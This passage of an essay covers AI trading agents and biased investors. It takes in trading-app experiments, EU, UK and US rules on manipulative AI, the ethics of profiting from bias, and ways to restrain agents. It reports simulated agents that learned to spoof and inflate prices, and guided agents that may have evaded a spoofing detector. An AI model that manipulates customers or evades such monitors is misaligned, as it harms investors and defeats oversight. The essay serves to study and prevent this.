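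Mills also warns of personalised manipulation. In a summary of the review, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes AI that finds the prompt, framing or obstacle that works best on each person and adapts it in real time. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, Mills considers the existing framework sound, and the Consumer Duty will stay as it is. Within three to six months of the July report, the FCA is to review which activities it regulates, so the position of general-purpose tools could still change.

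### Testing the features of trading apps

A regulator judging whether a feature exploits customers first needs to know whether it changes their behaviour. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, tested four common features for the FCA on 9,140 people in the UK. Participants used a simulated app for five minutes, with 50 pence of real money to invest in nine invented shares and funds. Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, and every trade after the first allocation cost 2 percent of its value, so the best plan was to invest everything at the start and then stop trading. Participants could spend the remaining time copying out short codes for a penny each.

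One group used the plain app, and each of the others saw a single added feature:

- Prices flashed green when they rose and red when they fell.
- Notifications about price moves popped up every 15 seconds, including while people were copying codes.
- A leaderboard compared the participant's return with those of earlier traders.
- Purchases could earn points towards a £10 prize draw.

People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Notifications added 1.5 trades, or 11 percent, and the prize draw added 1.6, or 12 percent. The other two features did not significantly change the number of trades. The notifications were about recent gains, which did not predict the next price move, so they may have increased trading by encouraging trend chasing, but they also drew attention to the market. The prize draw was worth only a tenth of a penny to the average participant.

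None of the features made final portfolios significantly riskier overall, but among people aged 18 to 34, all except the flashing prices did. Flashing prices and the leaderboard each increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among others. These subgroup results are less certain than the main ones, but they matter because a feature that looks harmless on average can still affect the people a firm should worry about most.

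The extra trading didn't measurably reduce returns, but the experiment could hardly have detected a reduction. Each trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so 1.5 extra trades would lower returns by about 0.15 points. Returns had a standard deviation of 28.6 points, so chance alone would typically separate two groups of this size by nearly a point. Distraction cost people more than the extra trading did. With the added features, they copied 1.1 to 3.8 fewer codes and so gave up one to four pence, compared with less than a tenth of a penny in expected trading losses.

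A five-minute experiment with 50 pence can't show what happens to someone's savings over several years, and real apps combine many features. The size of the effect also seems to depend on trading costs. Gathergood and colleagues cite an Ontario Securities Commission experiment with no trading fees, in which points of negligible value raised trading by 39 percent.

Evidence from real customers is harder to interpret. A later study, *Playing the market* by Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, linked trading records from several apps to customers' credit files. Compared with customers of apps with few engagement features, customers of apps with many had significantly worse returns, and large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common among them, after adjustment for demographics. The researchers warn against concluding that the features caused the losses. *Expanding consumer access to investments*,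 an account of the FCA's work by the law firm Burness Paull, offers a strong rival explanation. It reports that the worse returns came almost entirely from cryptoassets and contracts for difference, which only the feature-heavy apps in this sample offered. Notifications might steer people towards those products, but people who already wanted them would also have chosen those apps.

In a December 2025 discussion paper, the FCA warned that some of these features could breach the Consumer Duty, according to BrokersView's *FCA Issues Warning on Trading Apps Pushing CFDs and Crypto*. The FCA's *Expanding consumer access to investments*, published in October 2026, lists next steps that include reviews of risk information and of the rules for promoting high-risk investments, but no specific rule on app features. For now, firms have to decide for themselves when engaging customers becomes unfair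 exploitation.

### Manipulative AI in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation, whatever the relationship between the parties. The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks them has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

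Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. The exploitation must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

An ordinary adult's loss aversion is not a protected vulnerability under point (b), because it doesn't come from any of the listed causes. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which aren't binding on courts, support this reading because they exclude difficulties that anyone might experience, such as loneliness, from "a specific social or economic situation". Under the guidelines, though, temporary circumstances such as heavy debt can qualify. An app that identified customers in debt and pushed them towards long-shot trades as a way to break even could therefore fall under point (b),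 even though people who aren't in debt often want to break even too.

Point (a) protects everybody. The Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, so loss aversion can be the means of prohibited manipulation even though it is too ordinary to be a protected vulnerability. The guidelines also recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which is important for a model instructed only to increase trading.

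The harm threshold will exclude many trading apps. Suppose a customer makes 100 trades a year at €1 each, and a model that selects notifications raises the number of trades by 11 percent. The customer pays an extra €11 in fees, which is hardly significant harm to one person. If an assistant persuades someone to put €20,000 of savings into leveraged bets and they lose most of it, the harm is serious enough to meet the threshold. Financial harm counts under the Act, and the factors in the guidelines include how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it builds up over time.

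The wording doesn't settle whether many small losses can count as significant harm. Point (a) covers significant harm to a "group of persons", a phrase missing from the corresponding part of point (b). If a million customers each lose €11, the group has lost €11 million. A regulator could argue that this is significant harm under point (a), but a court might decide that trivial losses don't become significant when added together.

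It is also hard to prove that customers would have decided differently. A firm's own randomised tests would be the best evidence. Like Sabour's trial, they could show how much a hidden goal shifts choices overall, but not which individuals would have chosen well without it. The ban covers only AI systems, and a prize draw that follows a fixed rule probably isn't an AI system, even if it exploits customers' taste for long shots.

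### European rules for online interfaces

A second European rule, Directive 2023/2673, applies to firms that make financial contracts with consumers remotely, whether or not they use AI or cause significant harm. Member states had to apply it from June 19, 2026. These firms must not design online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. Each state must address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking for a decision the consumer has already made, and making it harder to end a service than to sign up.

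The directive has a large gap when applied to trading apps. When an initial agreement leads to a series of similar operations, the directive's rules apply only to the initial agreement. They protect someone whom an app manipulates into opening an account, but probably not when it later manipulates them into individual trades. Because it is a directive, consumers also depend on the national law that puts it into effect.

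For the trades themselves, customers must rely mainly on an older duty in the EU's investment rules, which requires firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their clients' best interests. Unlike Regulation Best Interest, this duty applies even when the firm recommends nothing. It could cover the assistant that chooses a display to earn a fee, but it doesn't mention biases, so a regulator would have to make the argument already set out in the British guidance. The EU has also removed one of the incentives. Since the end of June 2026, brokers throughout the EU have been banned from taking payments from trading firms for sending them retail customers' orders.

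### Who has protection in December 2026

| Kind of exploitation | Who has protection | Main rule | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Anyone, but only against fraud | General fraud rules | Honest bets against other people's errors |
| Induced | Anyone in the market | Manipulation law | In the US, genuine trades without provable intent |
| Interface, US | Retail customers who receive a recommendation | Regulation Best Interest | Screens and notifications that recommend nothing; perhaps agents from other companies |
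| Interface, UK | Retail customers of authorised firms | Consumer Duty | Many general-purpose AI tools |
| Interface, EU: manipulation by AI | Anyone | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Smaller harms; features that don't use AI |
| Interface, EU: exploiting a vulnerability with AI | People vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Ordinary biases; smaller harms |
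| Interface, EU: manipulative design | Consumers making a financial contract at a distance | Directive 2023/2673, through national law | Probably each trade after the account is open, which leaves the general best-interests duty |

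## Is it unfair to profit from a bias when the law allows it?

The law allows an agent to bet honestly against someone else's error, but a lawful act can still be unfair. The word "exploit" confuses the question because it has two senses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a chess player who exploits a weak defence does nothing wrong. In the moral sense, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. An agent that profits from a bias always exploits the bias in the chess player's sense, and the dispute is over when it also exploits the biased person in the moral sense.

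### Process, outcome and treatment

A process is fair if everyone trades under the same rules and can get the same information. An outcome is fair if there is a good reason for who gains and who loses. Treatment is fair if it respects a person's own judgement.

Shefrin and Statman (1992), in *Ethics, Fairness, Efficiency, and Financial Markets*, divide fairness more finely, into seven claims behind American financial regulation: freedom from coercion, from misrepresentation and from impulse; equal information, equal processing power and equal bargaining power; and correct prices. Equal processing power means a minimum ability to make sense of information, or protection for people who lack it. Both this claim and freedom from impulse require outsiders to protect people from their own mistakes, so they can conflict with freedom from coercion, which includes the right to make a trade that others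 think foolish. Shefrin and Statman describe the claims that shaped the law without arguing for any of them. Their list therefore shows that people want protection from biases, but it doesn't establish that anyone owes them that protection.

The earlier long shot on a prediction market was a 5-cent contract with a 3 percent chance of paying $1. The process is fair if everyone trades under the same rules and the past win rate appears beside the price, but the outcome is still lopsided because money flows steadily from the buyers to professional sellers. The market could improve the outcome by barring anyone who has lost more than $500. But some of those people know the odds and buy for fun, so the market would be overriding a choice that wasn't a mistake.

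Statman, in *Behavioral Finance*, separates what investors want from the errors they make in pursuing it, and a bet made for fun is something they want. Dobson (2002), in *Method to Their Madness*, argues that there is nothing inherently wrong with economically irrational people and that they can even make business more ethical. That is a good reason not to treat every unprofitable trade as an error. But it doesn't apply to someone who wanted a higher return and misread the odds, and that person's trading record may look just like that of someone trading for fun.

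### Would the victim be better off without the agent?

Suppose a hurried owner is about to sell a share worth 110. An agent bids 108, and the next best bid is 107. The agent gains 2 from the owner's mistake, but the owner gets 1 more than if the agent had not bid. The bid also moves the price towards the share's value.

Whether the owner gains from the deal depends on the comparison. The owner would do better still by keeping the share. But the agent controls only whether it bids, not whether the owner sells, so its absence seems the right comparison for judging the agent. (The benefit disappears if the agent has driven away a rival who would have bid 109.)

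Even a deal that benefits both sides can be unfair. In the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer gives the example of a shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A buyer who needs the shovel gains from the purchase but may still have paid too much. Wertheimer suggests, with some reservations, judging fairness by what each side would have received in a competitive market with fairly complete information. By that standard, the hurried owner should have received about 110.

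But information costs money to produce, and people may fairly earn something from it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of professors, who profit from knowing more than their students. A firm that has spent years studying investors can make the same argument for keeping some of its profit.

The same entry describes a distinction John Locke drew that fits trading better. Locke thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine, because that was the going price there, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. An agent on an anonymous exchange resembles the corn merchant, since its bid of 108 is open to everyone, biased or not. A broker's assistant that chooses a display because of one customer's known weakness is closer to the anchor seller, although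 it changes the display and not the price.

Comparing outcomes with and without the agent also counts against induced exploitation. In the earlier example of a thinly traded share, the feedback traders would have kept their money if the agent had not started the price rise. Likewise, a customer whom an assistant steers into a bad sale would otherwise have kept the share. The argument that excuses passive exploitation therefore does not excuse the agent or the broker in these cases.

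The argument that exploiting biases improves prices has the same limit. *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets*, a handbook chapter, proposes market effectiveness as the ethical goal of automated trading. It predicts that prudent and ethical trading systems will evolve to promote that goal if regulators don't restrict them too much. Passive exploitation usually serves the goal, but staging a price rise works against it. The prediction looks optimistic given the simulations in which agents rewarded only for profit learned to inflate prices and to spoof. Those agents would presumably fail the chapter's tests for an ethical system, so how widely the prediction applies depends on how many real agents would pass.

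### If one trader refrains, will another step in?

In *Phishing for Phools*, Shiller and Akerlof use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own. They argue that competition makes phishing normal. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that if one business does not find and use a weakness that offers an unusual profit, another will.

A trader could argue that someone else would exploit the bias anyway. This has some force for passive exploitation, because the hurried owner will sell to somebody. It is a poor excuse for causing the mistake, just as a bicycle thief isn't excused because someone else would have stolen the bicycle. If anything, the argument supports a rule that binds everyone. Akerlof gives the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Once the financial industry became more competitive, even a well-intentioned agency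 lost business if it gave low ratings. A broker that gives up a profitable but misleading notification may face the same problem.

The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, objects that it offers no objective way to distinguish manipulating people from giving them what they want. One of the book's main examples is a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in airports and uses the smell to attract customers. Kling says that most people walk past, and that those who buy the rolls know they aren't health food. The objection is serious because calling buyers victims assumes that they acted against their own aims.

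A broker can get a partial answer by explaining the mistake to some customers and seeing whether they change their orders. If people learn that they are paying 5 cents for a 3 percent chance and still buy as often, they probably want the bet. If half of them cancel, the broker has been profiting from an error. The warning would have to be neutral, since an alarming one could put people off a trade they had good reasons to make.

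### Did the losers agree to play?

Shefrin and Statman compare the popular idea of a fair market to a game of bridge, in which it is fair to lose to a more skilful player but not to someone who has put a mirror behind your chair. On this view, people who trade accept that others may be better at it, and an agent that recognises a hurried seller is simply playing well.

Bluffing is acceptable in poker because the players have agreed to a game in which bluffing is the point. Someone who stages a price rise could claim to be bluffing too, but most people saving for retirement have not agreed to such a game. A false price can also harm people who don't trade, because managers and others use prices to make decisions such as which projects to fund.

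Consent is weaker when people don't know their own weaknesses. Under Hill's definition, which Wertheimer quotes, an offer is exploitative only if it creates or takes advantage of a recognised psychological vulnerability that disturbs a person's reasoning. This includes using a vulnerability that already exists, so the definition could cover passive exploitation too.

Defenders can answer that chess players don't know their blind spots either, and nobody expects an opponent to point them out. But a chess player who keeps losing soon learns that something is wrong, while an investor's results depend so much on luck that a bias can stay hidden for years. The disposition effect is also hard to notice because someone who sells winners and keeps losers can look back on a long list of profitable sales. In an anonymous market, however, the seller's broker knows who needs a warning and the buyer doesn't,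 so thin consent is a stronger complaint against the broker than against the buyer.

The steady flow of money from less to more sophisticated people raises a different problem. If the same guests always lost money at a weekly bridge game, a decent host would eventually lower the stakes, even if each game were fair. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti separates what people are responsible for from how severe the consequences for them should be. By that reasoning, a trend chaser may deserve to lose some money but not their savings.

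Softening losses too much could encourage people to gamble more, because they would expect others to absorb their mistakes. That is a reason to leave people with some of their losses, but not necessarily all of them. An agent on an exchange can't tell whether a trade is 1 percent of someone's savings or all of them, so brokers and lawmakers are better placed to limit the damage.

### Does AI change the moral question?

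According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), AI creates no new human biases but lets manipulators target existing ones on a large scale. Such targeting has a long history. A critical review published by the Cato Institute describes Akerlof and Shiller's earlier warning that advertisers use statistical tests to find out what works. In the two-squares experiment, a rule written by people steered choices about as well as the trained adversary did. For well-known biases, AI may mostly make exploitation easier and more common.

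AI seems to make a deeper difference when it finds a weakness that nobody has described. An investor can read about the disposition effect and try to resist it, so it is more reasonable to say that they accept the risks of trading. Nobody can warn them about a pattern that exists only in the numbers inside a neural network. AI also makes it easier to treat each customer differently, so a firm that once charged everyone the market price, like Locke's corn merchant, can start charging more to those in greater need, like his anchor seller.

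AI agents also make it less clear who is responsible. Goldstein argues that AI differs from earlier technology because it can act autonomously. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that unfair deals are too common for unfairness alone to count as exploitation. On his view, the exploiter must also believe, or be negligent in not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. A profit-seeking agent may have no beliefs about wronging anyone, and its owner may not know what it has learned, so a trade could be unfair without anyone being an exploiter.

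A negligence standard closes much of this gap. The simulations of bubbles and spoofing are public, so a firm that deploys a similar agent without testing it can hardly claim to be surprised by the same behavior. This moral standard is broader than the American fraud rules, which don't cover negligence. But it doesn't condemn modeling human error. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) notes that such models may also help developers build systems that work well in markets full of biased traders.

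### Is it fair to limit people's choices for their own good?

In 1911, Kansas let its bank commissioner refuse to register any security the commissioner judged unfair to investors. By 1933, every state except Nevada had a similar law. Shefrin and Statman recount how Massachusetts later refused to let Apple sell its first share offering there. Apple's success is weak evidence against such laws, which may also have blocked many failures. But the case shows how these laws can fail to respect investors' judgment, since the state overruled people who had judged Apple correctly along with those who were guessing.

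Those who protect people from their biases can have their own motives. William Petty, a seventeenth-century economist, called a lottery a tax on "unfortunate self-conceited fools" and thought the sovereign should protect them. The English crown did so by making lotteries its own monopoly. Statman (2009), in *Striking Regulatory Irons While Hot*, observes that self-interest usually underlies battles over regulation, although both sides argue in terms of fairness. For example, a broker that defends its customers' freedom to trade also protects its income from their trades.

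A ban can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If a regulator stopped agents from buying from hurried sellers, the owner in the example would receive 107 instead of 108. This is a strong reason not to ban passive exploitation, even for someone who finds it distasteful.

Milder measures leave the final choice to the customer. American law gives some borrowers three days to cancel a loan, but a three-day delay would be risky for someone trying to sell a falling share. People can also bind themselves in advance. Shefrin and Statman suggest that investors who can't bear to sell at a loss use stop-loss orders, which make the sale automatic. But these orders cluster near round numbers and feed price cascades, so other traders can target the orders that investors placed to guard against their own bias.

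The charge of paternalism is much weaker against rules that restrict firms instead of customers. If a broker is barred from choosing displays in order to trigger costly mistakes, the customer can still buy or sell whatever they like. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, takes this approach, calling for AI outputs that encourage reflection instead of exploiting biases and for organisations to prevent personalisation that preys on users' vulnerabilities.

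Under the framework, organisations should also define where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, which is difficult when every display influences someone. A broker could explain the likely effect of each display and let customers choose one when they open an account, before they have any losses to worry about. Respecting their judgement means accepting that some would still choose to see their purchase price and would hold losing shares too long.

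## How can an agent cope with biased traders without preying on them?

A developer who doesn't want to exploit people still has to build an agent that can trade among them. Trend chasers can push a price well past an asset's value, and noise traders make it risky to bet that the price will return to that value. The agent therefore needs protection from other people's mistakes, and enough restraint that it doesn't cause them or depend on them for its profit. These two aims call for different methods, and progress on one can set back the other.

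### Between two bad assumptions

An agent that protects itself in the simplest way, by assuming that everyone else is rational, may take a price rise as a sign of good news and buy at the top of a bubble. It also ignores useful evidence. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. It seems sensible to play paper against that opponent more than a third of the time.

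The opposite approach is to model other people's mistakes and choose the strategy that earns the most against that model. This fails when the model is wrong or people change their behavior. In the earlier worked example, an agent lost 100 by raising a price for feedback traders who never came.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a player gains 1 for a win and loses 1 for a loss, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses 1 every round. Choosing each move at random a third of the time averages zero against any opponent. A player who flips a coin each round to choose between these two strategies gains an average of 0.125 against the original opponent, but loses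 an average of 0.5 if the opponent switches to scissors.

A better compromise is to drop scissors first, because it is the worst reply to someone who favours rock, and to keep rock as a defence in case they switch to scissors.

| Strategy | Average gain against this opponent | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced play | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coin flip between the two | 0.125 | 0.5 |
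| Paper 7/12, rock 4/12, scissors 1/12 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such compromises, called the restricted Nash response. The player solves an imaginary game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play as well as possible:

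$$\max_x\left[\,p\,u(x,m)+(1-p)\min_y u(x,y)\right]$$

Here x is the player's strategy, m is the model of the opponent, y is any strategy the opponent might choose instead, and u is the player's average winnings. In the example, balanced play is best when p is below 2/3, and always playing paper is best when p is above 8/9. Between those values, the best strategy is the mixture in the last row of the table.

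*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) applied the method to Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Against one badly flawed opponent, setting p to 0.5 captured 46 percent of the gain from full exploitation at 6 percent of the risk. The agent models only the mistakes it is statistically confident about. Before playing a new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a preset budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it can't push the average loss above the budget. A fixed mixture of full exploitation and equilibrium play, using the same information about the opponent, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6.

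*Safe opponent exploitation* usually means something stricter. Jeary and Turrini (2023) define it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* as exploitation in which the player still expects at least as much as perfect play would guarantee. This rules out exploitation altogether in rock-paper-scissors, because a clever opponent can exploit any departure from balanced play. For games too large to solve exactly, they relax the standard and measure safety against the worst result that the player's own approximate strategy could suffer.

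A stock market is harder still, because nobody knows its exact rules and it has many players whose gains and losses needn't cancel out. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted Nash response to games with several players and payoffs of this kind, but an agent would still need a good model of how prices respond to orders. The strategy is also safe only for the player using it, so the person who favours rock still loses money.

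### Training against a hostile market

An agent can also learn to protect itself without a model of human error. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker against an adversary, a second learning program. At each of 200 steps, the market maker chose how far from the current price to place its bid and its offer. Within fixed limits, the adversary controlled the price trend, how often orders arrived, and how sharply the chance of a trade fell as the quotes moved away from the price. The market maker's reward was the change in the value of its cash and shares, and the adversary's reward was the negative of that change.

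When the adversary controlled only the trend, it learned to push the price down if the market maker held shares and up if the market maker was short. The market maker's best defence is to keep its position small, whether long or short. The table shows how different market makers then performed in a market with no adversary.

| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Average spread |
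|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 1.42 |
| Randomly varied markets | 66.7 | 11.8 | 1.36 |
| Adversary | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.44 |
| Ordinary market, small penalty for holding shares | 66.1 | 7.4 | 1.44 |

Adversarial training cost about 3 percent of average profit and reduced its variation by 44 percent. Customers paid almost the same spread, so the market maker didn't become safer at their expense. The last row shows that a developer could get most of the benefit with a simple penalty, but adversarial training doesn't require anyone to know in advance which risk to penalise.

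Spooner and Savani's market leaves out clustered orders and the effect of trades on the price, both of which matter among biased traders. Yang and Xu (2026) added both in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*. In their market, each trade makes others more likely for a while, as happens when stop-loss orders set each other off. In a one-step version, they show that a market maker should place each quote further from the price by exactly the amount that one trade moves it.

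The researchers judged market makers by their average result in the worst tenth of cases. In the harshest rising market, this was a loss of 4.9 after ordinary training, a gain of 4.5 after the older adversarial training and a gain of 10.7 with the new method. In several other conditions, including the standard market, the older method did slightly worse than training on randomly varied markets. The new method also gave the market maker a neural network with a memory, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the tougher adversary.

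*Robust Market Making* (2025) studies an adversarially trained market maker that can decline to quote. Declining to quote is one way to avoid a crowd's mistakes, but if every market maker withdraws during a panic, people who need to sell will get even worse prices.

### Practising among biased investors

A developer who does want the agent to prepare for human error can fill a simulator with it. Liu and colleagues built five kinds of flawed investor by changing the Bellman equation, the formula behind Q-learning:

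$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. P is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ is the weight on the future. Each flaw changes a different part.

| Investor | Change to the equation | Average daily profit in cents (standard deviation) | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
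| Rational | None | 1,060 (1,836) | Used for comparison |
| Limited ability | Chooses partly at random instead of taking the best action | 30 (2,711) | More liquidity, less volatility, less accurate prices |
| Short-sighted | Lowers γ | 163 (868) | Less liquidity, more accurate prices |
| Prospect-biased | Magnifies losses in R and distorts P | 117 (3,740) | More liquidity, less accurate prices |
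| Optimistic | Raises P for good outcomes | 455 (5,488) | Less liquidity, more volatility, less accurate prices |
| Pessimistic | Raises P for bad outcomes | 174 (562) | Less liquidity, otherwise little change |

The investor with limited ability chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value. The table shows the extreme case, where β is 0 and every choice is random. When β was 1, this investor earned 1,056 cents, almost as much as the rational investor. The profit column also shows the extreme case of the short-sighted investor, who ignores the future entirely. The profits come from only 100 simulated days, and the optimist's profits varied so much that the gap between the optimist and the rational investor could be due to chance.

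Biased investors can help other traders as well as harm them. The prospect-biased ones placed orders close to the middle of the spread, which made trading cheaper for others. The effects of each kind of biased investor also differ so much that an agent trained among one kind could be badly prepared for another. A sensible test would be to train the agent among four kinds and see how it copes with the fifth.

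Liu and colleagues didn't train an agent to withstand these investors. Ishbulatov proposes, but has not built, a more varied simulator that would draw a new group of traders for each run from a range of personalities learned from real trading data. Ishbulatov also notes that detailed personalities may add little, because in a classic experiment, programs that traded at random within a budget produced market outcomes about as efficient as those of human traders. But random traders don't reproduce the sudden large moves and bursts of volatility seen in real markets, which an agent needs to withstand.

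Another idea is to give the agent human biases of its own, in the hope that it will trade better. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* tried this with a Q-learning agent. It multiplied the agent's losses by up to 3 to imitate loss aversion, and made the agent experiment less after a run of success to imitate overconfidence. Multiplying losses by 1.5 or 2 did not consistently help, and higher multiples made results worse.

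This is weak evidence about trading among people, because the agent was the only trader in the market. It also had no pattern to learn, since its 200 prices came from a random walk, in which past price changes don't help predict future ones. Agents that started with shares did better, but probably only because the price happened to rise.

Practising among simulated biased investors, such as trend chasers, also has a serious drawback, because an agent rewarded only for profit may learn to start bubbles instead of avoiding them. The bubble-making agents in the simulations by Dou and colleagues learned in exactly this kind of market.

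### Removing the reward for causing mistakes

One way to prevent the second outcome is to stop rewarding profit that the agent's own price impact created. A simulator can run the same day with and without the agent, and the developer can then use this reward:

$$R=\pi-\lambda\max(0,\ \pi-\pi_0)$$

Here π is the agent's actual profit, π₀ is what the same trades would have earned at the prices from the run without the agent, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the agent made 150 by starting a price rise. Without the agent, the price would have stayed at 100 and the same trades would have earned nothing, so with λ at 1 the reward is zero.

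Now suppose the agent buys 100 shares from hurried sellers after good news. The price is 108, but the agent's own orders raise the average it pays to 108.50. It sells when the price reaches 110, as the price would have done without the agent, and again makes 150. At the prices without the agent, the same trades would have earned 200. The agent's impact reduced its profit, so there is no penalty. The formula therefore removes all the profit from induced exploitation and none from passive exploitation. It would also penalize a spoofer, because the run without the agent leaves out its fake orders as well as its trades.

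No published work seems to have tested this exact penalty, which has clear weaknesses. It depends on how well the simulator imitates people's reactions. It would also penalise an honest trader who buys on good news and sells as soon as others follow, if the price would not have risen until later without that purchase. For a market maker, π₀ is hard to interpret, because removing its quotes changes the prices at which everyone trades.

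### Teaching an agent not to spoof

A second option is to guide the agent with a program that recognises unwanted behaviour. Byrd used the network that had scored the self-taught spoofer. This network gives the agent's last 20 actions a score, Θ, which is higher the more they look like spoofing. Byrd tested two ways of using it.

The first reduces the agent's reward r for closing a profitable position:

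$$r'=r\,(1-\Theta)$$

A profit of $100 with a score of 0.755 counts as only $24.50. The second method changes the agent's choices directly. Before each action, it adds every option in turn to the recent history, scores the result, and sets the probability of choosing that option in proportion to

$$e^{\,Q(s,a)\,(1-\Theta)}$$

The more an action would complete a spoofing pattern, the less its expected profit counts. (If Q is negative, the formula works backwards and makes a suspicious action more likely. This shouldn't matter much for spoofing, which is profitable, but it could matter if a developer reused the method for other behaviour.)

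| Agent | Spoofing score | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Honest rules | 0.000 | $517 |
| Learning agent without the actions needed to spoof | 0.000 | $405 |

Guidance cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds. It also eliminated the rare but disastrous losses that the unguided agent suffered, so the cost is smaller after adjusting for risk.

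Byrd concludes that the guided agents remained profitable without learning to spoof. Their profits give reason to doubt this, since they made about 40 times as much as the honest rules. The fast traders who had been the spoofer's victims lost an average of about $84,000 to $86,000 each. That is far less than the $757,000 they lost to the unguided agent, but about 47 times the $1,776 they lost when trading alongside the agent that couldn't spoof. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that the simpler ones couldn't carry out, or a way to mislead the fast traders that the recogniser hadn't been trained to detect. A low score from the recogniser is consistent with either explanation.

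A detector that keeps learning should be harder to evade. Kurshan and colleagues describe an experiment in which one program learned to disguise spoofing as market making while a second learned to detect it. Eventually, the first program could escape detection only by switching to legitimate market making.

Byrd expects the method to work for any behaviour that a program can learn to recognise. Induced exploitation would be difficult to recognise because someone who starts a price rise to attract trend chasers only buys and later sells, whereas spoofing leaves a trail of cancelled orders. The recogniser would need data on other traders' reactions as well as the agent's actions. A developer could train it on simulated days, labelling those on which the agent's profit came from its own price impact.

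### Making outcomes more equal

A third option is to reward the agent directly for how other people fare. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2021), in *Profit equitably*, trained a market maker in a simulated exchange with many small customers. Each customer placed one market order a day, at a random time and in a random direction. The researchers compared the price each customer got with the market price a little later, and sorted the resulting gains and losses into 12 ranges. They then calculated an equality score:

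$$E=1+\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{12}p_k\log p_k}{\log 12}$$

Here p_k is the share of customers in range k. The score is 1 if all the customers are in the same range and 0 if they are spread evenly over all 12. The market maker's reward was its trading profit plus a weight, η, times the change in this score. With η at 10, the market maker will give up to $10 of rewarded profit to go from complete inequality (0) to complete equality (1).

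As the weight rose, the market maker learned to quote narrower spreads and place orders at more price levels, and customers' results varied less. Among market makers that followed fixed rules, those with more equal customer outcomes tended to earn less. The learned strategies offered a better trade-off between profit and equal outcomes than the fixed rules, but Dwarakanath and colleagues still conclude that market makers lose money by making outcomes more equal.

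The score measures only how equal customers' outcomes are, so it would be a perfect 1 if every customer lost 5 cents a share. It also protects customers from unlucky timing more than from bias, since these customers traded at random and made no predictable errors to exploit. A developer worried about exploitation could add a penalty for customers' average loss, or for any extra loss among customers with a known bias.

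The same reward includes a second restraint that is more like the price-impact penalty. Profit from the spread counts in full, but profit from a change in the value of shares the market maker already holds counts for 30 percent at most. This gives the market maker less reason to follow a trend or start one. But losses on those shares also count less. The market maker's profits varied least at 30 percent, the highest weight tested, so lower weights left it more exposed to price moves.

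### Can a restrained agent compete?

The main objection to all these methods is that a restrained agent will lose to an unrestrained one. In Byrd's market, a firm that chose guidance gave up roughly $40,000 a day. Its investors could move their money to an unrestrained rival, and the victims would be no better off. The firm could also become a victim itself if its agent relies on the order book.

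The objection is strongest for induced exploitation in an anonymous market, where nobody can choose to trade with the more honest agent. It is weaker where firms compete for customers. When Dwarakanath and colleagues added a rival that followed fixed rules, the learning market maker quoted narrower spreads to win business, and its customers had more equal outcomes. An agent that only bets against existing errors would lose little under the price-impact penalty. Spoofing is also less profitable than it looks once fines and the occasional disaster are counted.

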